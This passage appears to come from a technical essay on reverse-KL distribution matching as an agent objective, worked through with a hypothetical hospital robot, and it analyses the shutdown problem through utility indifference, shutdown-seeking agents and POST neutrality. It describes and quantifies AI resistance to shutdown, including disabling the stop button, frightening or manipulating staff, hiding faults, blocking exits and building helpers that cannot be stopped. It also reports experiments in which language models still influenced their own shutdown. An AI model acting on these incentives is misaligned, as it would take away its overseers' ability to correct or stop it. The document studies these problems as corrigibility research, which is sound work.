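A target that gives replacing the coin a probability of one in a million discourages the robot from replacing it, but enough flips will still make the replacement worthwhile. No number of flips is enough when the target probability is zero, because an outcome with actual probability q and target probability p* contributes q × log(q/p*) to the reverse KL, and for any q above zero this term grows without limit as p* approaches zero. The agent can keep the divergence finite only by giving probability zero to every outcome that has probability zero under the target, which is why Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues call reverse KL "zero-forcing" in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025).

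### The cost of a small risk

Suppose the hospital robot has a probability p of falling down a staircase, the target gives a fall the probability d, and everything else matches. The divergence is then

cost of the risk = p × log(p/d) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − d))

When p is small and d is much smaller still, this is roughly p × [log(p/d) − 1]. The penalty grows roughly in proportion to p, but only logarithmically with 1/d. The table lists the penalty in nats.

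| Target probability of a fall | Actual risk 0.1% | Actual risk 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.0059 | 0.082 |
| One in a trillion | 0.0197 | 0.220 |
| 10^−24 | 0.0474 | 0.497 |
| Zero | infinite | infinite |

Making the risk ten times as large multiplies the reverse KL divergence by 10 to 14. Lowering the target probability from one in a million to one in a trillion adds only 0.0138 nats to the divergence when the risk is 0.1%. At one in a trillion, the 0.1% risk lowers the expected log-reward by 0.0276 nats, but it also raises the entropy by 0.0079 nats, which offsets part of the loss.

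For comparison, one flip of the coin that lands heads 60% of the time adds 0.0201 nats. If the robot had to accept a 0.1% risk of a fall to get a fair coin for one flip, it would very slightly prefer to take the risk, even though its target gives falls a probability of one in a trillion.

Differences in risk also have little effect on a single choice. If one route carries a 0.1% risk of a fall and another 0.2%, the target gives both routes equal probability and the same small chance of a fall on each.

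| Target probability of a fall | Trips by the riskier route |
|---|---|
| One in a million | 49.8% |
| One in a trillion | 49.5% |
| 10^−100 | 44.4% |
| 10^−2000 | 1.0% |

Few designers who wrote "one in a trillion" would expect the robot to take the more dangerous route almost half the time. The robot strongly prefers the safer route only when one choice covers many trips. If it chose one route for the next 1,000 trips, and the target gave each choice equal probability, it would choose the riskier one about once in 1.5 billion choices.

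### When no policy avoids the event

If the target gives falls a probability of exactly zero, both of the robot's routes have infinite divergence, and so does deliberately falling down the stairs. Every policy scores minus infinity, so the objective can't rank one above another.

In fully probabilistic design, the problem appears as a division by zero. If every action in some state might lead to a forbidden event, every expected mismatch is infinite, so the optimal rule gives every action zero weight and the weights cannot be normalized. The backward pass carries the infinite mismatch to any earlier action that might lead to that state, so a single unavoidable hazard late in the task can leave the policy undefined from the first step. Kárný and Molnárová rule this out by assuming that at least one set of decision rules keeps the expected loss finite.

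A standard language model gives every text some probability, so its reverse KL to a target is infinite if the target gives any text probability zero. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, trained models to include a given word, such as "amazing", in everything they wrote. Their strictest target gave probability zero to any text without the word. Reverse KL to this target was infinite throughout training, so they could not minimize it or use it to measure progress.

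*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) considers a softer target, in which a reward of 1 for each valid output tilts the base model towards valid outputs. As the temperature falls, this tilted distribution approaches the strict target, which is the base model restricted to valid outputs, but the reverse KL from the tilted distribution to the restricted one is infinite at every temperature above zero. For example, if half of the base model's outputs are valid and the temperature is 0.1, the reverse KL is infinite even though the tilted distribution produces an invalid output only about once in 22,000 times and the forward KL is 0.000045 nats.

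Planning researchers faced the same difficulty years earlier. In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) give the example of planning an ascent of Mount Everest. Every route carries some risk of death, so if death has infinite cost, every plan has infinite expected cost. They propose two ways to make the plans comparable, and both have counterparts in distribution matching.

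### A minimum probability for every outcome

One way to keep scores finite for all policies the agent can follow is to give death a large but finite penalty. The equivalent for a distribution matcher is a positive minimum target probability for every outcome, which puts a lower bound on the log-reward.

The penalty is hard to choose. In an example from Kolobov and colleagues, one action costs 1 and leads to a dead end half the time, while another costs 3 and always reaches the goal. With a penalty of 4 for dead ends, both have an expected cost of 3, so minimizing expected cost does not favor the safe one. They prove that any penalty above some threshold gives the same best plans as putting safety first, but they know of no principled way to find that threshold in advance. On benchmark problems, a penalty of 500 was enough, and planning with it was at least ten times as fast as putting safety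 first explicitly.

If one unit of penalty equals one nat, a penalty of 500 corresponds to a target probability of about 10^−217. A designer who thinks in probabilities would probably not choose one nearly that small. No threshold makes the two approaches agree exactly for a matcher, because a matcher can randomize. In the two-route example, the share of trips by the riskier route shrinks as the target probability of a fall shrinks, but it reaches zero only in the limit.

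### Minimizing the forbidden event first

The alternative is to rank policies by the probability of the forbidden event and use everything else only to break ties. Kolobov and colleagues first find the policies most likely to reach the goal, then choose the one with the highest reward among them. With this ranking, the robot would always take the route with the 0.1% risk.

Dymetman shows that, as the temperature falls towards zero, a reward for valid outputs with a KL penalty gives the same ordering. His example has five outcomes, three of them valid. One policy keeps the valid outcomes in exactly the right proportions but produces invalid ones 7% of the time. Another produces invalid ones 2% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on an outcome that should have 36%. The second policy ranks higher once the reward for a valid outcome exceeds about 16 times the temperature, because the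 five-point gain in validity then outweighs the large distortion of the target's proportions.

This ordering also changes how much an agent would do to gain control. Suppose the robot could lock a fire door that leads to the stairs and so remove the 0.1% risk of a fall. The target gives locking the door a probability of one in a million, so locking it adds about 13.8 nats to the divergence. If the target gives falls a probability of one in a trillion, locking the door is worthwhile only if it protects at least about 700 trips. A robot that minimizes falls first would lock the door for a single trip, even if that only lowered the risk from 0.1% to 0.0999%. It would do so even if the target gave locking the door probability zero, unless the designer had given locked fire doors the same priority as falls.

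The earlier limit on the value of a new tool no longer applies, because the divergence that the tool could remove is infinite. Without the priority rule, an exact zero creates an equally strong incentive to eliminate a risk completely, but none to reduce it partway, since the score is minus infinity before and after. The priority rule rewards every reduction because it minimizes the event's probability first. It therefore creates the strongest incentive for control of any of these objectives when the agent can never quite rule out the event. The rest of the target also has little effect on which policy the agent chooses, because an agent that estimates risks to many decimal places will rarely find two policies exactly tied.

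Behavior depends heavily on which event has first priority. If the designer forbids the robot to enter the pharmacy, it can stay out and has nothing further to gain. If the designer forbids falls, it may never leave its dock. The climbers in the Everest example can't meet their first priority by staying at home, because it is to reach the summit. They would accept any expense to raise their chance of success from 90% to 90.0001%.

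### Leaving out part of the target

Reverse KL is much more lenient about omissions. Suppose the agent never produces some part of the target, called a mode, that has total probability m, and keeps everything else in proportion. Each remaining outcome's probability is then p*/(1 − m), so log q − log p* equals −log(1 − m) for every outcome that actually occurs. The average is the same number:

cost of dropping a mode = −log(1 − m)

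Dropping a mode that should occur 1% of the time adds 0.010 nats to the divergence, while giving a 1% probability to an event that the target makes one-in-a-trillion adds 0.220. Dropping half of the target adds 0.693 nats, and dropping 99% of it adds 4.6. Dymetman proves that the divergence from such an omission is smallest when the remaining outcomes stay in proportion. So if the target sets aside 1% of the robot's time for safety checks (or for being shut down), skipping them entirely adds almost nothing to the divergence.

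Reverse KL penalizes a policy for collapsing to a single mode, although *TMPO* (2026), which presents a training method for diffusion models, states that this can happen "without penalty". The missing outcomes' own terms in the sum are zero, but the policy gives the remaining outcomes more probability than the target does, which raises the divergence. If the target has 1,000 equally probable modes, collapsing to one gives a reverse KL of 6.9 nats. A reverse KL of 0.01 nats guarantees that the policy hasn't completely dropped any mode with more than 1% of the target's probability.

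An agent that can produce a mode freely and safely has no reason to drop it, because matching the target exactly gives a divergence of zero. But it may drop the mode if producing it risks an outcome to which the target gives zero probability. Suppose the target has the robot visit a rooftop ward on 30% of trips and gives falls zero probability, but each trip to the roof carries a one-in-a-billion risk of a fall. Any chance of going to the roof makes the divergence infinite, while never going makes it 0.357 nats, so the robot never delivers to the patients there. If the target instead gave falls a probability of one in a trillion, the risk would add about six billionths of a nat per rooftop trip to the divergence, and the robot would go there on almost exactly 30% of trips.

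The agent's own limitations can have a similar effect. Dymetman trained a tiny language model to write sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, with the rule that the last symbol must equal the first. The model received only the previous symbol as input, so it chose the third without access to the first. Nine of the 27 possible sequences obey the rule. With a reward of 5 times the temperature for a valid sequence, the model put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it could write by repeating the previous symbol. At 10 times the temperature, it put 97% on 000 alone. The other six valid sequences should have had about 49% of the probability, but the model gave them almost none.

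Dymetman attributes this collapse to reverse KL, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximizing expected reward and treats the KL penalty only as counteracting that maximization. The two explanations are compatible because rewarding validity more heavily is the same change as lowering the target's temperature, and it reduces the influence of the entropy term.

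### Other divergences

Forward KL reverses both asymmetries. Dropping any mode makes the divergence infinite, while giving a forbidden outcome probability p adds only −log(1 − p). Other divergences lie in between. Go and colleagues compared forward and reverse KL with total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. The table shows how each divergence penalizes the two kinds of mistake. Their scales differ, so the penalties are comparable only within a row.

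| Divergence | 0.1% risk of an outcome with target probability zero | Dropping a mode of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | infinite | 0.105 |
| Forward KL | 0.0010 | infinite |
| Total variation | 0.0010 | 0.100 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.0007 | 0.072 |

Total variation and Jensen–Shannon can rank policies even when none avoids the forbidden event, but they penalize violations of an absolute ban only mildly. Under Jensen–Shannon, the penalty for a 0.1% risk of a forbidden outcome is about one twenty-eighth of the reverse-KL penalty for the same risk when the target gives that outcome a probability of one in a trillion. A designer can't strengthen the penalty by changing the target, because the target probability of the forbidden outcome is already zero.

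The α-divergences are a family with an adjustable parameter, α, that runs from forward KL at 0 to reverse KL at 1. For α below 1, Kruszewski and colleagues give the penalty for probability on forbidden outcomes as 1/(1 − α) per unit. The penalty for a 0.1% risk is about 0.002 at α = 0.5 and about 0.1 at α = 0.99, so a designer can choose how severe a ban should be. Kruszewski and colleagues also show that when α is very close to 1, training is almost the same as maximizing the share of valid outputs. That brings back the rule of minimizing the forbidden event first, along with its drawbacks.

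The Tsallis divergence that Kungurtsev and Russo use for control has a similar parameter, r. They state that, like KL, it is finite only if the target gives some probability to everything that can happen. By their formula, that is true only when r is at least 1. Below 1, the penalty is again at most 1/(1 − r) per unit of probability. Above 1, the penalty for improbable outcomes rises steeply. With r = 2, a 0.1% risk of an event that the target gives a one-in-a-trillion probability adds a penalty of about a million, compared with 0.0197 under KL. Very small target probabilities would then deter outcomes as strongly as designers probably expect, but it would also make planning harder.

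Go and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with several divergences on tasks that included positive sentiment, required words and balanced mentions of men and women. Reverse KL generally satisfied the stated preference best but gave the least varied text, while forward KL generally satisfied it least and gave the most varied text. Jensen–Shannon balanced the two well, though no divergence was best everywhere. On the required words, training on Jensen–Shannon even achieved a lower forward KL than training on forward KL itself, probably because the latter was noisier. When the model had enough capacity to represent the target exactly, reverse KL still narrowed its output early in training, but the model later recovered the rest of the distribution.

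More recent work has moved to reasoning tasks. Kruszewski and colleagues trained models to write proofs that the Lean proof checker could verify. Models trained with α near 1 had the highest success rate on a single attempt, while those trained with low α solved the most problems when given 256 attempts at each. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) also favours forward KL, which it approximates within groups of sampled answers. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), however, found that a reverse-KL penalty towards the starting model worked better than a forward-KL one in its mathematics training, probably because forward KL kept the output too random.

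A forward-KL penalty does not always prevent collapse either. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that one strategy still takes over once its reward advantage is large enough relative to the weight on the penalty. If the starting model uses two strategies equally often, the trained model uses the better one 99% of the time when its advantage is about 50 times that weight, compared with 4.6 times under a reverse-KL penalty.

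For safety, the more serious problem with forward KL is that it allows forbidden outcomes. In Dymetman's three-symbol example, the model that minimized forward KL to the valid sequences covered them far better than the collapsed model did. But only 39% of the forward-KL model's outputs were valid, barely more than the initial 35%.

### Zeros as safety constraints

A target probability of zero works well as a hard limit on the agent's own actions, since the agent can comply whenever the target leaves it another action. But the limit covers only the forbidden action, so a robot that may not open the pharmacy door can still ask a porter to open it.

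If the target gives an outcome zero probability, which actions this rules out depends on the agent's model of the world. If the model wrongly gives falling zero probability on a dangerous route, the robot will calculate a finite divergence for that route and take it. A learned model is more likely to err the other way and give every outcome at least a tiny probability. Every action then seems to risk a forbidden outcome, so every divergence is infinite and the objective again fails to rank the actions.

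Guillen Pegueroles and Russo use bell-curve targets, whose density is never zero. In their example of steadying a number around zero, the log-reward is 22.5 nats lower at 3 than at 0, and 250 nats lower at 10. The penalty grows with the square of the distance from zero, which strongly discourages large deviations without making every policy infinitely bad.

They define safety separately, by requiring the probability that the number exceeds M times its starting size to stay below δ at every time step. In their example, M is 3 and δ is 0.1, so the controller may have almost a 10% chance of exceeding the limit at any given step. They then work out which errors in the controller's model would still leave the system safe. Model errors matter because a controller whose model underestimated the strength of its pushes by half behaved very differently from one with the correct model.

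A limit of this kind would remove the hospital robot's incentive to keep reducing a risk indefinitely. If the limit for falls were 0.2% per trip, both routes would be acceptable, and the robot would have no reason to lock the fire door. If the limit were 0.05%, neither route would be acceptable, and locking the door might be the only way to make a delivery.

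## Writing acceptance of shutdown into the target

The hospital managers' first target covered only the two corridors, so it gave shutdown a probability of zero. Under reverse KL, a robot with that target has to rule out every shutdown to keep its divergence finite. The designer can repair the target by giving shutdown some probability, but the result depends heavily on how they do it.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, don't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) also requires that any new agents they build obey shutdown commands.

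A small model is enough to test a target against these requirements. On any day, a member of staff may press a stop button on the robot. The robot then complies, by parking until the next morning, or resists, by driving on. Beforehand, it can do things that make a press more or less likely. (The figures for the robot are illustrations worked out from the KL formula, not published results.)

### A fixed chance of shutdown

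Suppose the target is a joint distribution over whether staff press the shutdown button and how the robot responds. It gives 99% to days without a press, 1% to a press followed by compliance, and almost nothing to resistance. If staff press the button on 1% of days, a robot that always complies matches this target. But a robot that disables the button, so that no presses occur, diverges from the target by only 0.010 nats a day, because reverse KL gives a small penalty for dropping a 1% mode. The total over a year is 3.7 nats.

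A modest improvement elsewhere can outweigh this. Suppose a larger parcel rack would raise the robot's reliability from 98% to the target's 99% but also cover the button. The higher reliability reduces the divergence by 0.0039 nats per delivery, so fitting the rack lowers the total divergence if the robot makes at least three deliveries a day.

The designer can also make the means of preventing shutdown improbable under the target. If the target gives covering the button a probability of one in a million, doing so incurs a one-time penalty of 13.8 nats. A robot that makes 20 deliveries a day gains about 0.067 nats a day on balance from the rack, so it recovers the 13.8 nats in about 205 days. Soares and colleagues object to penalties of this kind because an agent that still gains from blocking the button has a reason to search for ways to block it that avoid the penalty. They would rather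 build a system that never runs such a search.

A fixed press rate causes more trouble when it differs from the real one:

| Target's chance of a press | Actual chance | Mismatch per day (nats) | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0 | none |
| 1% | 0% | 0.010 | very slight, to bring presses back |
| 1% | 30% | 0.78 | prevent presses |
| 30% | 1% | 0.31 | cause presses |

A one-in-a-million act, such as frightening the staff, would become worthwhile after 18 days if it permanently lowered the press rate from 30% to 1%. An equally improbable act that raised the rate from 1% to 30% would become worthwhile after 45 days.

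Designers can't avoid this by estimating the rate more carefully, because the right rate depends on how the robot behaves. If the robot develops a fault and staff start pressing the button on 30% of days, a target of 1% gives the robot a reason to stop them from pressing it just when they most need to.

A target that covers shutdowns but not button presses is even worse. If staff press the button on 30% of days and the target has a shutdown on 1% of days, the robot can match the target perfectly by ignoring 29 of every 30 presses.

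### Leaving the press free

The third design makes the press a free factor, so its target probability always equals its actual probability and the press rate adds nothing to the divergence. The design also sets the target probability of resistance after a press to one in a billion. Resisting then adds 20.7 nats, so if nothing else depends on whether the robot resists, it does so about once in a billion presses.

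Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, distinguishes general preferences from preferences conditional on a request. His dog would generally rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but once he tells it to drop the thing, it would rather drop it. A target that specifies what should follow a press directly expresses a conditional preference of this kind, without any estimate of how often presses should happen.

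The rest of the target has to depend on the press too. Suppose the target gives the day's urgent parcel a 99% chance of arriving whether or not there is a press. A parked robot delivers nothing, which adds 4.6 nats to the divergence. If staff press on 30% of days, preventing presses reduces the divergence by an average of 1.38 nats a day. After ten days, this offsets the 13.8 nats added by using a method of prevention that has a one-in-a-million probability under the target. The designer therefore has to write into the target that a parked robot delivers no parcels.

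With that change, a stopped robot diverges no further, which creates a new incentive. Suppose that pressing the button now retires the robot for good. A robot that matches its target has zero divergence whether it works or not, so it has no reason to seek or avoid a press. But the robot with the faulty door diverges by 0.223 nats each day it works and by nothing once retired. It could block a fire exit until someone presses the button, an act to which the target gives a probability of one in a million. It does this 0.08% of the time with 30 days of work ahead, about 50% with 62 days, and 99.98% with 100 days.

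This is the opposite of the survival drive that Omohundro described. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) discusses a similar result from 2016 about agents whose rewards are negative everywhere except in a shutdown state, where they are zero. Such an agent shuts itself down immediately if it can. A matcher that can't reach its target is in much the same position, because its score is a sum of negative numbers that ends when it stops. It will usually take a better option if one is available. If the target assigns a probability of one in a thousand to asking for a repair, and the repair would work, the robot is a thousand times as likely to ask as to block the exit.

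The robot instead favors avoiding shutdown if the target weights all paths equally, as it does when the objective rewards absolute entropy. With ten two-way choices ahead, the robot is 1,024 times as likely to avoid the person with the button as to take a route that leads to a press. Giving each path that begins with resistance a tiny weight also fails once there are enough of these paths. If each gets a billionth of the weight of complying, 30 further two-way choices create about 1.07 billion of them, and the robot resists 52% of the time. To prevent this, the designer has to fix the total probability of resistance, however many paths follow it.

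### Utility indifference

One way to remove an agent's incentives to resist or seek shutdown is to add to its reward whatever it would lose by shutting down, or subtract whatever it would gain. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) begins with an AI that people want to be able to destroy if it turns on them. Someone could stand ready to detonate explosives, but this would only give the AI a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. An AI that was indifferent to whether the explosives went off would have no such reason.

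Soares and colleagues analyzed this in a three-step model in which the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. If they don't press, the agent gets its normal utility. If they press and it shuts down, it gets a fixed utility. They proved that the agent will give up some utility to prevent a press if this fixed amount is too low, or to cause one if it is too high.

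For example, suppose a day without a press of the shutdown button is worth 10 to the agent, and staff would press it on 30% of days. Hiding the button lowers the chance of a press to 5%, and behaving alarmingly raises it to 90%, but either act reduces the value of a day without a press to 9. The agent hides the button if shutdown is worth less than 6.2 to it, and behaves alarmingly if shutdown is worth more than about 10.2. As the reduction in value from manipulation shrinks, both limits move towards 10. Soares and colleagues therefore set the value of shutdown equal to the most utility available without a press, which here is 10.

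They consider too high a payoff for shutdown potentially very dangerous. An agent that can't press its own shutdown button might deliberately cause harm to get the programmers to press it. The robot blocking the fire exit is a mild example.

The same correction works for the distribution matcher. With the faulty door and 100 days ahead, the robot would avoid 22.3 nats of divergence by retiring, so a 22.3-nat penalty for retiring removes the gain. But the penalty has to change with the robot's prospects, because a correction that was right when the designer calculated it can later make the robot less safe than no correction. If someone repairs the door and the penalty stays the same, retiring becomes 22.3 nats worse than working. This exceeds the 20.7-nat penalty for resisting, so the robot resists a press 83% of the time.

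Armstrong's later version recalculates the correction so that staying on and shutting down always have the same expected utility. Thornley points out that such agents behave as if they were certain they would never be shut down. They may begin projects they will almost certainly be shut down before finishing, and they have no reason to keep the shutdown mechanism working. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists preserving the shutdown switch as a requirement, along with not wanting to prevent or cause its use.

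A matcher with a free press factor plans with the real chance of a press, so it avoids the first fault but still has the second. If the button breaks, the press rate falls to zero, the free factor in the target falls with it, and the robot has no reason to report the breakage. The designer can give "reports a broken button" a high probability in the target, but this adds a separate goal that doesn't follow from indifference.

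### Agents that seek shutdown

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. People put barriers in its way and remove them once it has done useful work. In one example, the shutdown button is in a safe with a cryptographic lock, and the AI works for people in exchange for access. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and turns itself off, so the goal also serves as a tripwire for a dangerous ability.

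They also argue that shutdown is an unusually easy goal to finish. The AI that wanted one pink car could always make success slightly more certain, but an AI that has shut down can't do anything further. An AI is also unlikely to be wrong about whether it has shut down, since an agent that is still thinking knows it is still on.

Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that training could miss this goal in several ways. The AI might learn to care about pressing the button, and disconnect the button so that it can press it repeatedly. It might try to maximize the number of times it shuts down. If it wants only a temporary shutdown, it might first set up defences to protect itself while it is off. The same concern applies to a robot that parks overnight and has a target for the next day. An AI that regarded all its copies as itself might try to destroy them too.

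Distribution matching would limit how hard such an agent tries to get shut down. Suppose the target gives a robot a 99% probability of being retired by the end of the week, and staff will press the shutdown button only if the robot frightens them. Staying on then adds 4.6 nats to the divergence. If the target gives frightening people a probability of one in a million, the robot does it about once in 10,000 weeks. If the target instead gives retirement a probability of 100%, staying on makes the divergence infinite, so the robot frightens them every time.

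The standard objection to shutdown-seeking, which Soares and colleagues raised, is that the AI will manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson think the problem is less serious than it looks, because people who notice such an AI trying to disempower them can let it shut down. This works when people can recognize the threat in time and can do without the AI. It also teaches the AI that threats work, which would be bad if staff later switched a copy back on.

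### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory's length is the time until shutdown. Such an agent can prefer one way of spending five minutes to another, but has no preference between any five-minute trajectory and any ten-minute one.

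Given some conditions that Thornley expects competent agents to meet, POST implies Neutrality, which means that the agent never makes a sacrifice just to change the probabilities of different trajectory lengths. In his example, a misaligned agent cares only about paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip and has a 10% chance of going on to make two more. If it resists, it has a 90% chance of going on, but resisting uses up the time in which it would have made the first paperclip.

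| Paperclips | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (90%) | 3 (10%) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (10%) | 2 (90%) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes the average resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the two options separately for each length, and at each length allowing shutdown is better by one paperclip. Thornley argues that neutral agents would almost never resist, since resisting nearly always uses some time, energy or computing power. The exceptions include accidents, such as a paperclip factory standing on top of the only shutdown button. He recommends having several independent ways to shut the agent down.

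Neutrality resembles a free press factor, but the two objectives weight the possible lengths differently:

free press factor: minimize the sum over lengths of [actual probability of the length × other mismatch given that length]

neutral agent: minimize the sum over lengths of [fixed weight × other mismatch given that length]

The robot with the faulty door gains from a press under the first objective because retiring early makes the long, badly matched trajectories less probable. Under the second objective, the weights stay fixed, so the only effect of blocking the fire exit is to add 13.8 nats at every length. A neutral version of the robot would therefore leave the exit clear.

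A target that makes all lengths equally probable wouldn't have this effect, although it also produces random choices between lengths. If shutdown comes early 90% of the time and the target probability is 50%, the mismatch is 0.37 nats, and a matcher has a reason to delay shutdown. Thornley treats random choice as evidence that the agent has no preference between the lengths, whereas a matcher aims for a particular mixture of them.

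Neutrality can also make an agent careless about being shut down. Thornley describes an agent that can earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing. Stealing will almost certainly lead to its shutdown, which would lose it a further $100. The neutral agent steals because stealing earns $1 more than working at either possible shutdown time. Thornley replies that people can then shut it down and retrain it to care about the law. A satiated robot with a free press factor is just as careless, since it loses nothing when staff switch it off.

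### Training agents to choose at random

*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley et al.) introduced a training method for POST and tried it on simple agents in small gridworlds. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models.

In the gridworlds, an agent collects coins before it shuts down, and can lengthen its run by stepping on a button that delays shutdown. It plays the same grid 32 times in a row. Each time it chooses a run length, its reward for choosing that length again shrinks, so it gets the most reward by varying the length and collecting the best coins available at each. The shrinking reward works much like the −log q term in distribution matching. Cullen and colleagues measure neutrality by the entropy of the lengths the agent chooses, which is at most one bit when there are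 two lengths. They measure usefulness by the share of coins the agent collects out of those available at the length it chose.

Two kinds of agent scored 0.75 and 0.77 bits on new grids. They were also 11% and 18% more useful than agents trained with an ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues tentatively attribute this surprising result to random choices preventing overfitting.

They then trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 written choices between short and long tasks. On new choices of the same type, Qwen's probability of picking a long task fell from 99.5% to 48.7%, and Llama's from 78.9% to 50.2%. Both almost always picked the better task of each length.

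A more relevant test used 500 prompts that the training hadn't prepared the models for. Each offered a way to make a later shutdown more likely. Taking it raised the expected score but lowered the score at every length, so a neutral agent should always refuse.

| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown | Prompts on which influencing was the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 62% | 59.4% |
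| Qwen, after | 30% | 0.6% |
| Llama, before | 42% | 53.0% |
| Llama, after | 23% | 0% |

Training that only made the models more random would have moved both averages towards 50%, so the results suggest that something like Neutrality carried over. But the models still influenced their shutdown in 23% and 30% of cases, well above the 0% that a neutral agent would score. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so was better at every length, so it may have learned to leave shutdown alone rather than to be neutral. Both models are small, and they only chose between labelled options in a prompt, without having to carry them out.

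Thorstad mainly objects that POST makes agents less useful. In one of Cullen and colleagues' grids, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 before the normal shutdown, or delay shutdown and reach one worth 4. An ordinary agent always takes the 4. A perfectly neutral agent takes each coin half the time and averages 3, yet gets the maximum usefulness score because it collects everything available at each episode length. If the second coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness, which they plan to test separately.

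Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who refuses to pay taxes because they would be richer for it whether or not they end up in jail. That reasoning ignores how paying affects the chance of jail. Thornley discusses a similar case in which someone refuses to pay a shady character $10 to protect a parked car. Refusing is a mistake because the owner would rather pay and keep the windshield intact than save the money and find it smashed. A POST agent has no such preference between a long trajectory and a short one, so its reasoning is consistent, but it still loses the coins. It is unclear how much would be lost in practice, because Thornley expects deployed agents to face uncertain trajectory lengths, where a neutral agent can still make long-term investments.

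### Influencing the person who presses

Leaving the press factor free removes the direct reason to manipulate staff, but other parts of the target can bring it back. Suppose the target puts complaints on 1% of days, and a visible fault leads to complaints on 20%. Hiding the fault reduces the divergence by 0.43 nats a day, so an act of concealment with a one-in-a-million probability under the target becomes worthwhile after 33 days. Hiding the fault also removes the main reason staff would press the button, even though the robot has no goal concerning the button.

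Thorstad argues that a sensible agent would treat a request to shut down as evidence that continuing is probably more harmful than it thought, so an agent that cares about harm should then want to stop. The matcher can use this evidence only if its target assigns the harm low probability and its model of the world connects the request with the harm. Even then, the argument gives it no reason to stop if it is confident that the people asking are mistaken.

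Thornley expects that if neutral agents try to avoid shutdown, they will do so openly, because hiding the attempt takes extra resources and they won't spend any just to make early shutdown less likely. In an earlier version of the experiments, Cullen and colleagues explicitly told a smaller Llama model that it could delay shutdown by influencing a human overseer. Training lowered the rate at which it did this from 91% to 47%.

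### Successors

An agent that accepts its own shutdown may still build another agent that doesn't. If the hospital robot's target covers only its own behaviour after someone presses the shutdown button, the robot can comply perfectly while a helper it built carries on with the deliveries.

The designer can extend the target so that after a press, everything the robot has built must stop as well, with a one-in-a-billion chance of anything else. Suppose the robot needs a helper for a day, and the target makes helpers with and without a stop button equally probable. With a 30% chance of a press, a helper without a button adds an expected penalty of 6.2 nats, and the robot builds one about once in 500 times. But if staff press on only 1% of days, the expected penalty is 0.21 nats and the robot builds one 45% of the time. It then also has a reason to prevent presses, because the penalty applies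 only if someone presses. The designer can avoid both problems by giving unstoppable helpers zero probability in the target, whether or not anyone presses, as long as the robot can be sure that the helper's button works.

POST offers no guarantee here either. Replying to a question about *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, one of its defenders conceded that POST agents would create subagents if this looked good enough at every trajectory length. Thornley hopes that an agent wanting help will copy itself, since copying is easy and the copies will also be neutral. To build a capable helper that isn't neutral, the agent would probably have to train one, and would then face its own alignment problem.

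Neutral agents can have a reason to build a helper that resists shutdown. In a case that Thornley adapts from Soares and colleagues, a coin toss will reveal whether an agent can earn $3 or nothing at a later step. If it can earn $3, staff will probably shut it down before it does. The agent can build a robot in advance that resists shutdown only if the toss reveals $3. The robot raises the agent's average total given a late shutdown from $2.50 to $3.33 and leaves its total given an early shutdown at $2, so a neutral agent builds it. If building the robot costs $1 of the first step's earnings, the agent doesn't build it.

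A matcher with a fixed target over complete trajectories doesn't have this particular incentive, because it evaluates its options by the same standard before and after the news. But the neutral version of the robot with the faulty door would have the incentive, because the fixed weights that stop it from blocking the fire exit also make it compare outcomes within each trajectory length.

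## What language models trained with reverse-KL objectives show

The hospital robot chooses its actions by comparing possible futures with a target. The closest systems in wide use are language models fine-tuned with a reward and a KL penalty. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict which they prefer. Training then raises the language model's predicted reward while penalizing divergence from the base model. As with any base policy, this minimizes reverse KL to an implicit target, with the penalty weight as the temperature. Developers set that target through their choice of base model, reward model and penalty weight.

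### Bayesian inference or reward maximization

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this procedure is more like updating beliefs than maximizing reward. The base model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the target is the posterior. If the base model gives a polite reply and a rude one equal probability, and the evidence favours the polite one by four to one, the posterior is 80% polite and 20% rude.

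The Bayesian view gives a reason for the KL penalty, which can otherwise look like a practical fix. Without the penalty, the best policy produces only the text with the highest reward, even if the reward captures people's preferences perfectly. The Bayesian view also separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it. For example, a developer who wants a model that never swears can choose as the target the base model's distribution with every text containing a swear word removed and the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. Sampling from the base model and discarding texts that contain swear words gives samples from this target, so the developer can check whether it is the right one before training.

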